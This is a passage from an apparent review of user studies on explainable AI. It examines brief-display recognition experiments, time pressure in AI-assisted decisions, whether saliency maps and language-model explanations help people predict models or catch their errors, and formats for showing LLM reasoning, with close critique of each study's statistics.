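Of the 466 people recruited, 176 passed the screening questions. Each did 72 trials, for a total of 12,672. If these were spread evenly over the six kinds of picture and five durations, each combination had about 420 answers and a standard error of at most 2.4 percentage points, without accounting for similarity between answers from the same person.

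The paper shows the accuracies only in a graph, but its text describes which differences were significant. At 33.3 milliseconds, people recognized the predicted expression more often from outlines and SketchXplain sketches than from the photograph, which many took for a neutral face. Accuracy rose with display time for every kind of picture except the bare saliency map, and at longer displays no other picture did better than the photograph. SketchXplain did better than CLIPasso, and the bare saliency map did worst. From 66.7 milliseconds on, people also identified more of the relevant action units with SketchXplain than with any other picture except the photograph.

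The comparison with saliency maps is not quite fair, because a map is meant to be read together with the photograph, and without it people see only coloured blobs. Zhang and colleagues had a sensible reason to leave the photograph out, since it could have revealed the expression by itself, but their test therefore provides little evidence about saliency maps as people normally use them. People did better with the version with masked regions, but still recalled fewer action units than with SketchXplain.

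A more serious limitation is that a sketch can look happy simply because the network's output was "happy", since the program adjusts each sketch to better match the name of the predicted expression. People who recognize the expression learn the network's output, but they may learn nothing about how the network reached it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how well a picture communicates a prediction, which differs from forward simulation. They also describe the sketches as a rationalization, not an account of the network's internal mechanism.

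The experiment had no condition with unlimited time. A pilot study with 80 people included displays of up to 500 milliseconds and found no significant differences from 166.7 milliseconds upwards, but even 500 milliseconds is brief. The team suspects that the differences between pictures may shrink when people think slowly. It also applied SketchXplain to photographs of skin lesions, but without brief displays, because lay people would first need substantial training to recognize the signs of melanoma. Brief displays therefore work best for things people already know well, such as faces, and few units of a deep network are that familiar.

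### Why display time changes comparisons with networks

Vision researchers have long used brief displays to study what people recognize before they have time to think or move their eyes. *Sparks of Explainability* describes rapid-recognition experiments in which people decide whether a photograph contains an animal while a mask reveals only some of its important features. These experiments measure how much of a photograph, and which parts, people need for quick recognition. If accuracy rises steeply once a few features are visible, people probably use those features.

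The correct answer is the content of the photograph, as in Biessmann and Refiano's experiment with partly hidden faces. Participants do not predict a network's output, so the experiment does not test whether they understand the network. The results are still useful in the thesis for training networks to rely on the same parts of an image as people do.

When an experiment compares people with a network, the choice of display time can decide which does better, a problem that does not arise in comparisons between two explanations. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) point out in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that display time has no direct equivalent in an algorithm without memory. An ordinary image classifier performs the same calculation however long the photograph stays on the screen, whereas people's accuracy depends on how long they look.

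In *Can Deep Learning Recognize Subtle Human Activities?* (2020), 54 participants saw photographs for 50 to 800 milliseconds and answered two-option questions about what people in them were doing, such as drinking or sitting. Their accuracy across the three activities ranged from 72% to 80% at 50 milliseconds and was above 90% for each activity at 800 milliseconds. A network with 85% accuracy would therefore be more accurate than people at 50 milliseconds but less accurate at 800.

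Viewing time affects accuracy less when images are easy. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), people who saw an object for 100 milliseconds were about 92% as accurate as they were with two seconds. A later MIT project showed images for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, with 50 possible answers and more than 200,000 trials. According to MIT News' *Image recognition accuracy*, the project found that existing test sets contained mostly images that people recognize after a short look. Larger networks of the time had improved considerably on these easy images but less on images that take people longer, so a test set of easy images makes networks look closer to people than they are.

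Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether people and networks make the same mistakes. Error consistency measures this by applying Cohen's kappa, described earlier, to whether each answer is right or wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) explains that when both sides are right nearly all the time, their correct answers almost inevitably overlap, so only the few mistakes show whether they work in similar ways.

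Brief displays make people less accurate and so provide more mistakes to compare, which makes kappa less sensitive to any single mistake. Suppose a person and a network each classify 200 photographs. One more shared mistake raises kappa by 0.11 if both are right on 95% of them (ten mistakes each), but by only 0.02 if both are right on 70% (60 mistakes each). Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, note that researchers had previously reported kappa without confidence intervals, so some apparent differences between networks may have been noise.

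The extra mistakes people make after a brief display are useful only if they depend on the image. Someone who missed the object, rather than misinterpreting it, might make random mistakes. Klein (2024), in *Error Consistency between Humans and Machines as a function of presentation duration*, tested displays from 8.3 to 266 milliseconds, each followed by a mask. At 16.6 milliseconds, or two frames on the monitor, people still sorted images into eight classes far better than chance, and the agreement between different people's mistakes was already stable. This suggests that even after very short displays, people's mistakes depend partly on the image.

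Which of two explanations is easier to read can depend on how long people see them. In the SketchXplain experiment, the photograph was harder to read than a sketch at 33.3 milliseconds but easier at longer durations. Researchers who tested only one duration could have reported either order, depending on which one they chose.

### Explanations under time pressure

Many people who use AI have to decide quickly, for example in an emergency room, so a few recent experiments have varied time pressure while people used a model's advice. These experiments show how people use explanations when they are in a hurry. They don't measure how well people can predict a model, because the participants saw the model's output and had to decide whether to follow it.

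*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) varied both the explanations and the time. Its 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people get right only about 55% of the time. They first decided alone, then saw the output of a simple text classifier and confirmed or changed their decision. The classifier's output was wrong for half of the reviews. One group saw no explanation, another saw words highlighted by LIME, and a third saw an explanation written by ChatGPT.

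Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules, in random order. Under the first rule, participants earned 50 cents for each correct decision. Under the second, they also lost 80 cents for each mistake. Under the third, they earned the 50 cents only if they decided correctly within 30 seconds, shown on a countdown timer.

Haduong and Smith measured how often people who had been wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who had been right resisted wrong advice. Without a time limit, the written explanations improved both measures. The time limit cancelled this benefit, and both measures fell significantly ($p < 0.01$, without correction for multiple comparisons). With LIME, both measures also fell under time pressure. Overall accuracy was still highest with the written explanations, but time pressure lowered accuracy slightly on average.

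Participants took about 30 seconds per review without a time limit and about 20 seconds with a 30-second limit. They did not run out of time, so the limit probably did harm by making them feel rushed. One participant reported going along with the AI's decision on the timed reviews and looking for typos and missing punctuation on the others.

The result has two limitations. First, ChatGPT was only asked to justify a given label and could have argued just as well for the opposite one, so its written explanations did not explain the classifier. The result therefore concerns persuasive text more than explanations of a model. Second, each measure rests on little data. Someone whose initial answers are right 55% of the time will have, on average, only about two chances to resist wrong advice in eight reviews. With about 100 people per group, that makes roughly 220 chances per condition and a standard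 error of up to 3.4 percentage points, so small differences between conditions could be noise.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens by following logical rules. Depending on the condition, participants received a recommendation before answering, a recommendation after a first answer, a random mix of these two and no recommendation, or no recommendations at all. In the first experiment, 159 people completed four five-minute blocks that alternated between timed and untimed. Once they had experienced time pressure, they behaved much the same way after it was removed.

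The same carryover may have affected the experiment by Haduong and Smith, so the true effect of time pressure could be larger than they measured. Swaroop and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, in which each of 316 people worked either with or without time pressure throughout. Under time pressure, people followed wrong recommendations more often when the recommendations appeared at the start than in the other conditions, and they also answered faster. People without time pressure showed no such pattern.

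The likely reason is that a recommendation is a starting point, and people in a hurry have less time to move away from it. Swaroop and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which extra time weakened the tendency to stay close to the recommendation. They also cite Cao and colleagues, who found that time pressure can raise or lower reliance on advice, depending on the task and on when the pressure begins. Every recommendation in the alien experiments came with an explanation, so the experiments can't show whether the explanations helped or hurt.

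Results from medicine point in the same direction but are weaker. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of AI advice in pathology, average reliance on the advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, based on 280 assessments in each condition. Confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 and 3.63 out of 5.

Of these experiments, only Haduong and Smith's can show whether explanations help more or less under pressure. Explanations helped less under pressure in that experiment, but one task with a simple classifier is not enough to settle the question for deep networks. The experiment was found through a single search of preprints, so others may exist.

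### Unit prediction with and without a limit

None of the unit-prediction experiments by Borowski, Zimmermann, Fel, Colin and their colleagues compared results with and without a time limit. Such a comparison may exist elsewhere, but the well-known scores for natural exemplars and feature visualizations all come from participants who worked at their own pace.

A deadline would probably lower accuracy more with feature visualizations than with natural references, because people in the Tübingen laboratory took 3.7 seconds longer with the visualizations. Suppose, for illustration, that people need 5 seconds to reach 92% with natural references and 8.7 seconds to reach 82% with feature visualizations. If $d'$ grows with the square root of time, a 4-second deadline would reduce accuracy to about 90% and 73%, widening the gap from 10 points to 17. But if people learn nothing new in the last few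 seconds, the gap would stay about the same.

Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people a limit of, say, 2, 4 or 8 seconds per trial, or no limit. Each person should have only one limit, because of the carryover that Swaroop and colleagues found. The researchers would also have to count missed deadlines as guesses, worth half a point each. Dropping these trials would leave only the ones that people could solve quickly, making the slower explanation look better than it is.

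## Experiments where an explanation accompanies a prediction

In Haduong and Smith's experiment on time pressure, participants saw a classifier's output before they decided whether a hotel review was fake. In many experiments without a time limit, people also see a model's prediction, with or without an explanation, and then judge the case themselves or say whether the model is wrong. This task resembles everyday use of AI more than guessing which photograph activates a unit does, but it measures a different ability.

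### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

When participants can see a model's output, they are scored on whether they give the true answer, such as the right label or the solution to a puzzle, rather than on whether they predict the output. They can then do well without understanding the model, since anyone who copies a model that is right 80% of the time scores 80%. Participants who do understand the model can still do badly, because knowing why a network outputs "wolf" helps only if they can tell that the animal is a husky.

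Suppose that a model is right in a share $a$ of cases. People follow its correct outputs with probability $f$, and find the right answer in spite of its wrong outputs with probability $r$, the recovery rate. Their accuracy is

$$A = a f + (1-a)\,r.$$

An explanation that makes people more willing to follow the model raises $f$ but tends to lower $r$. The two changes can cancel, so $A$ may stay the same even though people behave quite differently.

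*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) gave the same people both tasks. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a photograph of a bird and four Grad-CAM maps, one for each of four possible species, without the species' names. They picked the map they thought belonged to the correct species and the map they thought belonged to the network's choice. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| What people had to find | Network was right | Network was wrong |
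|---|---|---|
| The network's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| The correct species | 71.2% | 26.4% |

When the network was wrong, people still identified its prediction about half the time, but they were no better than chance at identifying the correct species. The maps helped them work out what the network had chosen, but not which bird was in the image. A study that measured only one of these abilities would have misled readers about the other.

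### Guessing the wrong label

Two image studies from 2020 are early experiments on predictions and errors. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) told participants that a network had mislabelled a photograph and showed them the right label. Participants then tried to pick the network's wrong label from five options. This is a kind of forward simulation in which people know the output is a mistake.

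In one condition, people also saw five saliency maps of each photograph: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, and three from a method that looks for the 20, 40 or 50% of the image that best preserves the network's output. In the first experiment, people chose correctly 73% of the time with the maps and 81% without them. The two conditions were not strictly comparable, because they used different photographs and 36 of the 45 workers took part in both.

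The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions, with a separate group of participants for each. Each condition yielded 1,000 answers, and accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without them ($p < 0.01$).

People could score 73% without any explanation because the four other options were random labels from ImageNet's thousand. For a photograph of a husky, the options might be "wolf", "teapot", "violin", "barn" and "lemon", and most people would pick the wolf. The maps may have distracted people from simply choosing the label closest to what the photograph showed. The results by type of error fit this idea. When the network had confused things that look alike, the maps lowered accuracy from 84% to 66%. When it had judged from only part of an object, accuracy was slightly higher with maps (57% against 52%), but not significantly.

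The study shows that this set of five maps didn't help, but one map alone might have done better. The size of the harm is also uncertain. Only 42 workers gave the 1,000 answers with maps, so a few careless ones could have lowered the score noticeably, and the statistical test treated photographs, not workers, as the independent units.

### Advice about a person's age

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, had 1,058 people guess ages from photographs of faces. Some guessed alone, while others first saw a network's prediction. Some of those who saw the prediction also saw a saliency map, which came from one of three sources:

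- the network that made the prediction, whose maps mostly marked eyes, wrinkles and the mouth
- a second network, trained on photographs whose background brightness gave away the age, whose maps often marked the background too
- a random process that put coloured blobs near the edge of the picture

The prediction itself always came from the first network, so any difference between these groups had to come from the maps. These were the average errors:

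| Help given | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 years |
| Prediction only | 8.4 years |
| Prediction and its own map | 8.0 years |
| Prediction and the second network's map | 8.5 years |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 years |
| Prediction from "Pat", a friendly cartoon robot | 8.0 years |

The network alone was off by 8.5 years. Seeing its prediction helped people, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. People did as well with a named cartoon robot as with the genuine map. The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so it could have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one.

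Chu and colleagues also measured trust by how close a person's guess was to the network's prediction. Random maps did not significantly reduce trust, but the margin of error allows for a shift of up to about 1.5 years, a large part of the normal distance between guess and prediction, so it's too early to conclude that people ignore bad explanations. Participants also rated the random maps only slightly lower than the genuine ones for being understandable and reasonable (4.7 and 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7).

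Participants' comments suggest why. One noticed that the random maps missed the face but went along with the predictions because the ages seemed mostly right. People can check an age by looking at the face, so a map adds little. Participants got only a short guide to reading the maps, and Chu and colleagues accept that thorough training might have changed the result.

### When accepting is the wrong habit

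In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave people five practice questions with feedback, then asked them whether a network's label for a photograph was correct. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence score. Some also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images with that label. The analysis covers 320 lay participants.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet photographs | Dog breeds |
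|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and map of the most important pixels | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and map of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar images gave the best result on ImageNet photographs but nearly the worst on dogs, where people did significantly worse with them than with the score alone. A plausible reason is that three photographs of the wrong breed look like a good match to someone who can't tell the two breeds apart.

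The label was wrong for two thirds of the photographs in the pool, half of which the researchers had altered to fool the network. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any of the dog groups. People evidently accepted far too many labels, and none of the explanations prevented this.

The overall result also depends on the mix of photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet, people scored 84.8% with the confidence score alone and up to 88.8% with heatmaps. So heatmaps may help a little in ordinary conditions. But people with the map of eye-catching objects also did better than the network alone, and that map contains no information about the network, so at least some of the benefit may come from directing attention to the main object.

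### A formula that people could read

Deep networks are hard to explain faithfully, so unfaithful explanations might have caused these failures. A simple model avoids this problem because its formula is a complete explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from such a model. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and people saw either its prediction alone or its formula as well. All groups saw the same apartments and the same predictions.

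In the first experiment, people began by guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed clearly best, and those who saw the eight-feature formula guessed worst. More terms in a formula evidently made prediction harder, although more reference images had helped people predict units. People who saw the short formula followed the model's good predictions no more closely than people who saw eight features and no formula.

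The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's formula stayed closer to this prediction than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and the harm did not appear. In the fourth, the harm returned but was no longer significant when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distract people from the apartment. Both remedies are easy to apply, but the second works only if someone can identify the unusual cases in advance.

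### Confidence without accuracy

An explanation can also make people more confident in an answer without improving it. Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues tested this in a 2026 paper, which they revised in August and renamed *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*. The figures here come from an account of the paper, SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026).

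Twenty-seven people worked on visual puzzles, choosing the shape that completes a pattern. They answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation as well. The explanation was either text written by a language model or a heatmap. Accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer and 48.8% with the explanation. Confidence hardly changed when people saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation. However, everyone saw the explanation last, so some of the added confidence may come from seeing the same puzzle a third time.

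Signal detection theory shows how this can happen. Suppose that people accept a prediction when it seems well enough supported. If an explanation adds the same amount of apparent support to right and wrong predictions, people will accept more of both and feel surer each time. Their ability to tell right from wrong predictions will not change. For accept-or-reject answers, this ability is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

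where $H$ is the share of right predictions that people accept and $F$ is the share of wrong ones.

In another part of their study, Kim and colleagues showed people one bird prediction at a time with its Grad-CAM map. Participants believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, which gives a $d'$ of only $0.60 - 0.45 = 0.15$. In a two-alternative forced choice, that would mean about 54% correct. The maps therefore gave participants very little help in rejecting wrong predictions. The study had no condition without explanations, so it doesn't show that the maps caused people to believe those predictions.

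Explanations can add the same support to right and wrong predictions because a program that explains a prediction looks for evidence for it and usually finds some. In both cases, the reader sees a highlighted map or a paragraph of reasons and has to judge independently whether the evidence is good.

Readers may also use superficial cues, such as length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated how likely answers from three language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) were to be correct. They were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when those answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the wording of an explanation matched the model's internal confidence, for example by expressing uncertainty when that confidence was low.

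### Written reasons or a probability?

Cohen, Kraus and colleagues also compared different kinds of support on the visual puzzles, with 100 people in five groups. People without help solved 24.6%. The four groups that saw the AI's answers solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Two of these groups responded to the AI quite differently:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers |
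|---|---|---|
| Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| The AI's own probability of being right | 75.8% | 37.5% |

These rates are consistent with an AI that is right on 60% of the puzzles. The formula for $A$ then gives 57.0% accuracy with the explanation and 60.5% with the probability. The gap in overall accuracy is only 3.5 percentage points, despite the large gap in recovery, because the explanation group followed more of the AI's correct answers.

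The recovery rates have attracted the most attention, but the differences across the four groups were not statistically significant ($p = .055$). With 20 people in each group, this result isn't evidence that the rates are equal. The two groups in the table had the lowest and highest recovery rates of the four, and a gap between extremes chosen after seeing the results usually shrinks when the experiment is repeated. The paper's first version was titled *The Persuasion Paradox*. According to SmarterArticles, the revision no longer uses the word "persuasion" and concludes that no single kind of support works best everywhere.

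Their third experiment had the opposite result. Eighty people answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right on 60% of them. People who saw a language model's explanation scored 72.5%, compared with 55.5% for those who saw explanations adapted from human experts, 48.5% for those who saw the AI's answer alone and 47.0% for those who saw its probability. The language model group also had a higher recovery rate than the probability group, 47.5% against 35.0%.

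The explanation group outperformed the probability group by 25 points, mostly because it followed more of the correct answers. Solving the formula for $f$ shows that people followed about 89% of the correct answers when given an explanation and only 55% when given a probability. Better recovery accounts for just 5 of the 25 points.

The most likely reason for the difference between the tasks is that people can check an explanation of a logic question against the text in front of them. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, which readers have to translate back into shapes to check it. After five maze experiments with 731 people, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that people engage with an explanation when it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort. Cohen, Kraus and colleagues can't confirm that ease of checking caused the difference,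 because the AI and the style of explanation also differed between their tasks.

### Six formats for a model's reasoning

Language models now often show their reasoning in steps, which readers use to decide whether to believe the answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, September 2026) compared six formats for showing this reasoning. Fifty people recruited from classes at the researchers' university read GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic or factual research. The researchers chose problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then put a single error into some of the solutions.

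Each person looked for errors in six versions of one problem, one in each format. A false alarm is a report of an error in a correct solution.

| Format | False alarms | Errors located | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Majority answer of five attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
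| Series of smaller questions | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but are better at checking plain text. Their best example is the plan format, which was the most popular and was rated second for how much people would rely on it, but people located only 57% of its errors.

The evidence for several of the differences is weak. Each format had at most 50 judgements, split between correct and faulty solutions. The false alarm rates for plain text and smaller questions are consistent with 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24. If those are the counts, the 13-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points, and the main text of the paper reports no significance tests. Only two more people preferred plans than plain text (13 against 11). Participants most often chose plain text as the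 format that made errors easiest to detect, so their opinions were closer to their performance than the paper suggests.

The tests also differed somewhat between formats. The researchers put errors into factual problems in only two of the six formats, so correct solutions in the other four included a larger share of factual problems. If people raise fewer false alarms on factual problems, plain text had an advantage unrelated to its format. The gap in locating errors, 95.5% against 57.1%, is much larger and harder to explain this way.

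An earlier study, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), found that people judged solutions least accurately in plain text. It gave 125 students ten solutions to school mathematics problems, without a time limit. Each student saw either plain text or one of three interactive formats, which highlighted important numbers and let students go through the solution at their own pace. Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with plain text, 80.6% with interactive text, 82.5% with a format like program code and 85.6% with a diagram. They were also slightly faster with the interactive formats, but the difference was not significant.

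Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group did. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how readily students suspect an error, and one correct solution per person is too few to measure false alarms well. The results for finding the faulty step are more convincing, because students can't locate an error through suspicion alone. They found the faulty step 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with the diagram.

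The two studies disagree less than it seems, because they varied different things. Zhou and colleagues presented the same reasoning in four ways. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so the solutions also differed in length, wording and detail. A plan may be harder to check because GPT-5 writes a different solution when prompted to plan, not because readers have trouble with plans.
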